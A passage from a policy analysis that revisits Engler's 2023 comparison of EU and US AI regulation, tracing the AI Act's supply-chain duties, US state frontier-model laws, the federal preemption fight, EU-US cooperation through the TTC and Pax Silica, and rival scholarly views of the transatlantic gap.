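| American model developer | Documentation, information for the European developer, copyright policy, training summary. Also testing and incident reports if the model poses a systemic risk | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027 for models released earlier |
| European tool developer | High-risk rules: data quality, accuracy, robustness, risk management, human oversight, conformity assessment | December 2, 2027 |
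| Employer using the tool | Follow the instructions, assign human oversight, keep logs, tell applicants | December 2, 2027 |

If the tool also chats with applicants, its developer has had to make sure since August 2026 that they know it is AI.

Fine-tuning could in principle make the European company responsible for a general-purpose model as well. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the American company used 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25. Fine-tuning on cover letters might take 10^20 operations, 100,000 times fewer, so the American company would keep the duties for the original model.

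The Act therefore resolves most of Engler's question about who is responsible. It also requires the European developer and its American supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply with the high-risk rules. The harder technical problem remains, because a description of the model will not explain why a particular applicant scored badly, even though the developer can run thousands of test letters through the tool and compare the scores. If the supplier replaces the model with a new version, the developer may have to repeat the tests.

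The American company must already provide information about its model, while the European developer has until December 2027 to show that the tool is fit to judge applicants. Tools already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, so it could matter a great deal whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change.

### State laws on frontier models

The US rules closest to the EU's duties for the most powerful models came from the states, which Engler had left out of his comparison.

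California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They may not punish employees who report serious dangers. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

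New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 belongs to the same group. In June 2026 the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, listed Illinois with California and New York as states whose frontier safety laws should move to the federal level.

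Other states have had mixed results. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026 despite a veto request from the technology trade group CCIA. In Utah, a frontier AI bill failed in the state Senate after the Trump administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor then won a state Senate seat from the incumbent.

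Like the EU's rules, the three frontier laws make developers of powerful models assess severe risks and report incidents. But the three laws mostly concern catastrophes, while the EU's duties on copyright and on giving information to other developers also apply to many smaller models.

### The fight over preemption

Engler foresaw trouble over preemption, which had already held up a federal privacy law. By CCIA's count, states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. The group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

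The broadest attempt to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. Trump then tried to pressure the states directly. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so California's SB 53 stayed in force. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

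In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use AI. In return, large developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported immediate opposition from AI safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which objected that the draft turned the existing minimum into a maximum.

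Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a separate bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the September draft would require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. This would go well beyond SB 53, which lets developers release any model if they are open about its risks. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published the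 bill's text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

On November 19, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. If Congress adopted California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, New York's 72-hour deadline would survive under a federal floor but not under a federal maximum. With a floor, however, companies would still have to follow different rules in different states, which the industry wanted preemption to prevent.

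Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September and none had reached the floor. By November 29, Trahan had released only a summary of her new version. Any bill that Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

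## EU-US cooperation and the paper's reception

Besides new laws, Engler put some hope in the EU-US Trade and Technology Council (TTC) to narrow the gap. European officials had proposed the forum to the first Trump administration as a way to keep talking without the high stakes of a free trade deal. According to CEPA, that administration ignored the invitation. The Biden administration accepted, and at the first ministerial meeting, in Pittsburgh in September 2021, the two sides agreed on three AI projects. Engler thought these had produced some of the council's most concrete results.

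### What the council had produced by April 2023

The first project led to a joint roadmap on measuring trustworthy AI, which the two governments published on December 1, 2022. They made three commitments:

- to agree on common terms and build a shared collection of metrics and methods for testing AI
- to coordinate their work in international standards bodies
- to track emerging risks together, including cases where AI had already caused harm, and work towards compatible evaluations.

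The common terms mattered because regulators who define "robust" differently cannot easily use each other's test results. Engler thought both sides had reason to cooperate on standards, since the US had perhaps realized how much European standards would decide under the AI Act, and the EU needed help with the many it had to write. But he doubted that this work would prevent much misalignment, because the EU might settle many questions before American regulators had time to engage, and agencies such as the CFPB and the EEOC may have had little experience with standards bodies.

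The second project was a pilot of privacy-enhancing technologies in health and medicine. These let researchers analyze large amounts of data while keeping some of it private. With federated learning, for example, hospitals can train a shared model without moving their patients' records. In January 2023 the EU and US also announced joint research on AI for climate forecasting, emergency response, medicine, electric grids and agriculture.

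For the third project, the European Commission and the White House Council of Economic Advisers wrote a report on AI and work. They warned that AI could displace higher-skilled jobs that automation had not threatened before. They recommended paying for services that help people change jobs and investing in the agencies that keep AI used in hiring and management fair.

In the 2023 Brookings paper, Engler called this cooperation an early success, but he noted that the roadmap did "not commit to much" beyond sensible first steps. It did not require either government to change its rules. The council offered only an exchange of information on online platforms, where he expected serious conflict.

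### The last meetings under Biden

The council held its fourth ministerial meeting in Sweden on May 31, 2023, about a month after Engler's paper came out. The two sides published a first list of 65 shared AI terms and discussed a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies. The G7 adopted such a code in October. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg was unimpressed with the council as a whole, as the title of its *U.S.-EU Collaboration on Trade Issues Has Yet to Yield Substantial Deliverables* suggests.

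By the fifth meeting, in Washington in January 2024, economic security had become a major theme. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. and EU Advance Economic Security Cooperation at Ministerial Meeting* described talks on supply chains, export controls and investment in sensitive technologies.

The sixth meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, on April 4 and 5, 2024, still had senior chairs, including the US secretaries of state and commerce and two executive vice-presidents of the European Commission, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024). They released a longer list of AI terms and announced a dialogue between the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, and the US AI Safety Institute, a new part of NIST. Baccini (2024) wrote that Donald Trump's "long shadow" already hung over the meeting.

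The list of terms was a concrete result of the roadmap, but it came too late to affect the AI Act much. The European Parliament had approved the Act in March 2024 with its own legal definitions, which courts will apply.

Trump's return only partly explains the council's limits. Calcara (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, argues that Washington coordinated little with Europe on AI and security even under Biden. His clearest example is the "AI diffusion rule", export controls on AI chips that the Biden administration introduced at the end of its term. US and EU diplomats had already agreed on a vocabulary for AI risk, but the US decided alone to place stricter limits on some EU members, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states, than on others. European leaders feared this would interfere with free trade inside the EU. The Trump administration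 rescinded the rule in May 2025.

### Cooperation since January 2025

Since Trump returned to office, the EU and the US have dealt with each other on AI mostly outside the council. In April 2026 Calcara recommended regular policy dialogue so that neither side would surprise the other, which suggests that the council was no longer providing it.

The main new channel for EU-US cooperation is Pax Silica, a group the US launched in December 2025 to make AI supply chains less dependent on China. The EU was not a member at first, though Sweden and Greece joined on their own. The European Commission signed for the whole EU in June 2026, according to its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Paulic reported in *EU member states set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* that the declaration is not legally binding and leaves the EU free to make its own rules.

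That month, after US authorities forced Anthropic to block foreign access to its latest models on national security grounds, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told G7 leaders that the EU and the US needed to be "strong partners" in AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. The two sides had discussed an access scheme for "trusted partners", according to Nieuws.nl's *EU en VS bespreken toegangsregeling tot geavanceerde AI, meldt FT* (2026), which relayed a *Financial Times* report.

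The US also proposed a one-page statement on an AI partnership. It covered "pro-innovation" regulation, exports of AI technology and investment. 李 reported in *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系，聚焦监管协调与供应链安全* that some EU member states worried that Washington would use the partnership to promote American AI products.

In November the US tried to widen Pax Silica into a broader pact on economic security. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) described objections from EU countries to vague definitions, risks to their regulatory autonomy and the wording on superintelligence. None of the first ten countries to sign the resulting San Francisco Declaration was an EU member, according to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were expected to follow within days,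 according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026).

These talks are about access to chips, minerals and models, and governments can agree on supply chains while still disagreeing about hiring software. The TTC's AI projects dealt with how to tell whether a system is safe and fair, which is much closer to what Engler meant by alignment.

### The missing agency plans

Engler wanted the US government to make its agencies complete their AI regulatory plans, which only five of 41 had done. The government would then use the plans to check where US rules were likely to conflict with foreign ones, especially the EU's.

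Agencies wrote AI plans after 2023, but mostly about their own use of AI, so an agency with a careful plan may still have none for the companies it regulates. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to publish plans for managing the AI systems they use. The Trump administration replaced that guidance in April 2025 but kept part of the approach, and agencies must follow minimum safeguards when they use AI for "high-impact" purposes, such as assessing the risk that individuals pose or identifying faces in public.

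The Trump administration started reviews that look a little like the ones Engler proposed, but for nearly the opposite purpose. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told agencies to look for rules that needlessly hindered AI, to revise or repeal them. Trump had already ordered a review in February 2025 of foreign rules that burden American technology companies, and the White House named the DSA and the DMA as targets. Engler wanted to find conflicts and reduce them through cooperation, whereas the administration was collecting grounds for a trade dispute.

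### How states used the NIST framework

In April 2023 it was too early to know how many companies would adopt the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. Engler pointed to NIST's 2014 cybersecurity framework, which many companies had adopted, usually in part. NIST added a supplement on generative AI to the AI framework in July 2024.

States then gave the voluntary framework some legal force. Colorado's 2024 law, as originally passed, offered a defense to a company that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed the framework or a comparable standard. A Texas law that took effect on January 1, 2026, included a similar defense tied to the framework's generative AI supplement.

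This resembles the way harmonised standards work in the EU, but the NIST framework is much less exact. It lets a company set its own limit on risk, so a court may find it hard to say whether the company followed the framework.

The AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion. Both state laws refer to the latest version of the NIST documents, so a federal edit can change what a company must do to qualify for protection in Texas. Removing these references could also reduce the overlap in principles that Engler found, especially on harmful bias.

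### Sharing knowledge

Engler's last recommendation covered five kinds of exchange, including exchanges on sandboxes and AI assurance. In a sandbox, companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision. AI assurance is the testing, auditing and certification that let outsiders trust a system.

| Area | Engler's proposal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Open the EU's process to outsiders and make the standards free | A 2024 court ruling in favor of free access, but no general change |
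| Sandboxes | EU to publish results from its schemes | Separate schemes in EU countries and US states |
| Research | Joint funding, open-source tools, access to each other's public projects | Joint projects from 2023, but a US computing pilot for US-based researchers |
| Regulator exchanges | Direct contact between regulators in the same field | Some joint work, including on medicines in 2026 |
| AI assurance | A joint plan to encourage it | Separate audit and assessment rules |

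The EU's Court of Justice helped on standards in March 2024, when it ruled that the public had a right to see four harmonised standards on toy safety because such standards form part of EU law. The same reasoning should apply to the AI standards once they are finished. International coordination proved harder. CEN and CENELEC decided to write their own quality management standard for the AI Act because the existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, deals mainly with an organization's own goals rather than the risks to other people that the Act addresses.

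The word "sandbox" can refer to schemes with different aims. Under the AI Act, a company in a sandbox gets guidance on how to comply. A bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025 would instead let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. The EU and the US would therefore not learn much from each other's results.

Engler considered direct exchanges between regulators the most important item, and they have the best record. In July 2024, American, EU and British competition authorities published a joint statement on competition in generative AI. In January 2026, with relations much worse, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency still agreed on ten principles for using AI to develop medicines. Companies often submit the same drug to both agencies, so everyone involved has a practical reason to want similar expectations. This supports Engler's belief that specialists in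 one field can cooperate more easily than whole governments, although principles are again much easier to agree on than binding rules.

State politicians may offer another route. In December 2025 the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a think tank, took three state lawmakers to Paris and Brussels, including Doug Fiefia, the Republican sponsor of the frontier AI bill that later failed in Utah. GMF's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* proposed a regular dialogue between European and state legislators, starting with children's safety and uses of AI that both sides would ban. The dialogue would include a shared collection of audit and transparency reports. States are passing most of the American laws that resemble the EU's, so working with them may be more useful than waiting for Congress, but a state lawmaker cannot negotiate for the US.

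### Rival views of the gap

Other writers have compared EU and US AI regulation in different ways. The first four discussed here do not mention Engler, so they offer alternatives to his account rather than replies to it.

Two months after Engler's paper, the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, published *America Cannot Afford to Be like Europe in Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which argued that the US should avoid European rules altogether. Its main evidence is a study of more than 4 million apps, which found that the GDPR drove about a third of available apps off the market and halved the number of new ones. The foundation expected the AI Act to do similar damage by regulating unproven harms.

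Engler largely assumed that alignment was worth having, for trade and for better oversight, though he did not ask the US to copy the AI Act. He did not estimate what products might be lost as a result, and the foundation's criticism is strongest on this point. The app study is weaker evidence about the AI Act, because the GDPR applies to almost any app that handles personal data, while the Act's heaviest duties apply to listed uses. Counting lost apps also leaves out the privacy users gained, which the foundation concedes was real. GMF adds that the AI Act can hardly explain why Europe is behind in AI, since many of the Act's rules do not yet apply, and points to expensive energy, fragmented capital markets and limited access to computing power.

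A second view is that the gap between the EU and the US is smaller than people think. At a June 2026 conference that George Washington University co-hosted, the public policy professor Joseph Dunne said that both sides had started out wanting AI to be trustworthy and safe, and to help them compete with rivals. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic?* (2026) summarizes his case that the NIST framework and the AI Act now "rhyme more than they clash". Dunne also pointed to state laws, including an Illinois law that was the first in the country to require independent safety audits.

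Much of this is compatible with Engler, who also found that the principles matched. He saw the conflict in binding rules, where Dunne agreed that the two sides had taken different paths. The state laws are the stronger objection, because Engler left them out and they bring parts of the US closer to the EU.

At the same conference, the political scientist Andreas Jungherr presented a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about AI in policing and the military. Germans and Americans had similar views, accepting most uses but wary of weapons that kill without human control. Engler excluded policing and the military, so the survey does not test his comparison, but it weakens the idea that the rules differ because Europeans fear AI more. Engler expected at least a limited Brussels Effect, but Jungherr jokingly called the theory "Brussels fan fiction", and Dunne thought the AI Act was unlikely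 to produce such an effect.

In spring 2025, Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, wrote in *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape* that the two governments now wanted different things. She described a US administration that put rapid deployment and economic dominance ahead of oversight, and she expected it to defend American companies against European regulators. Her account fits the later dispute over platforms better than Engler's, which mostly treats divergence as a problem that both governments would like to solve. His recommendations offer little help when one government sees the other's laws as the problem.

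Nelson still hoped for agreement on a few "red lines", such as real-time facial recognition in public, automated firing and the denial of health insurance claims by algorithm. She saw the federal safeguards for high-impact uses as a sign of alignment with the EU's bans. That seems optimistic, because the safeguards allow the uses that the EU restricts, provided agencies manage the risks. The immigration enforcement agency has also since planned to spread its face-scanning app to local police.

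Another explanation is that the EU checks AI before sale, while the US punishes bad conduct afterwards. In *A Comparative Perspective on AI Regulation*, Benizri, Evers and colleagues (2023) call the assessment before sale the EU's most prominent requirement for high-risk AI. For the US, they cite a joint statement in which four federal bodies promised to use existing law against discrimination by automated systems. If this difference is basic, shared terms and metrics will not remove it, because a company in the EU must show that its system is sound, while an American regulator must show that a company broke the law.

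Engler noticed the same contrast in timing but put more weight on how many uses each side covered and what powers its regulators had. Some details support him. For most uses on the AI Act's list, including hiring and credit, the company carries out the assessment itself and no outsider checks the system before sale. The FDA reviews many medical devices before they reach patients, and the EU enforces the GDPR and the DSA largely after the fact. The difference in timing therefore holds for hiring software but not for the two systems as a whole.
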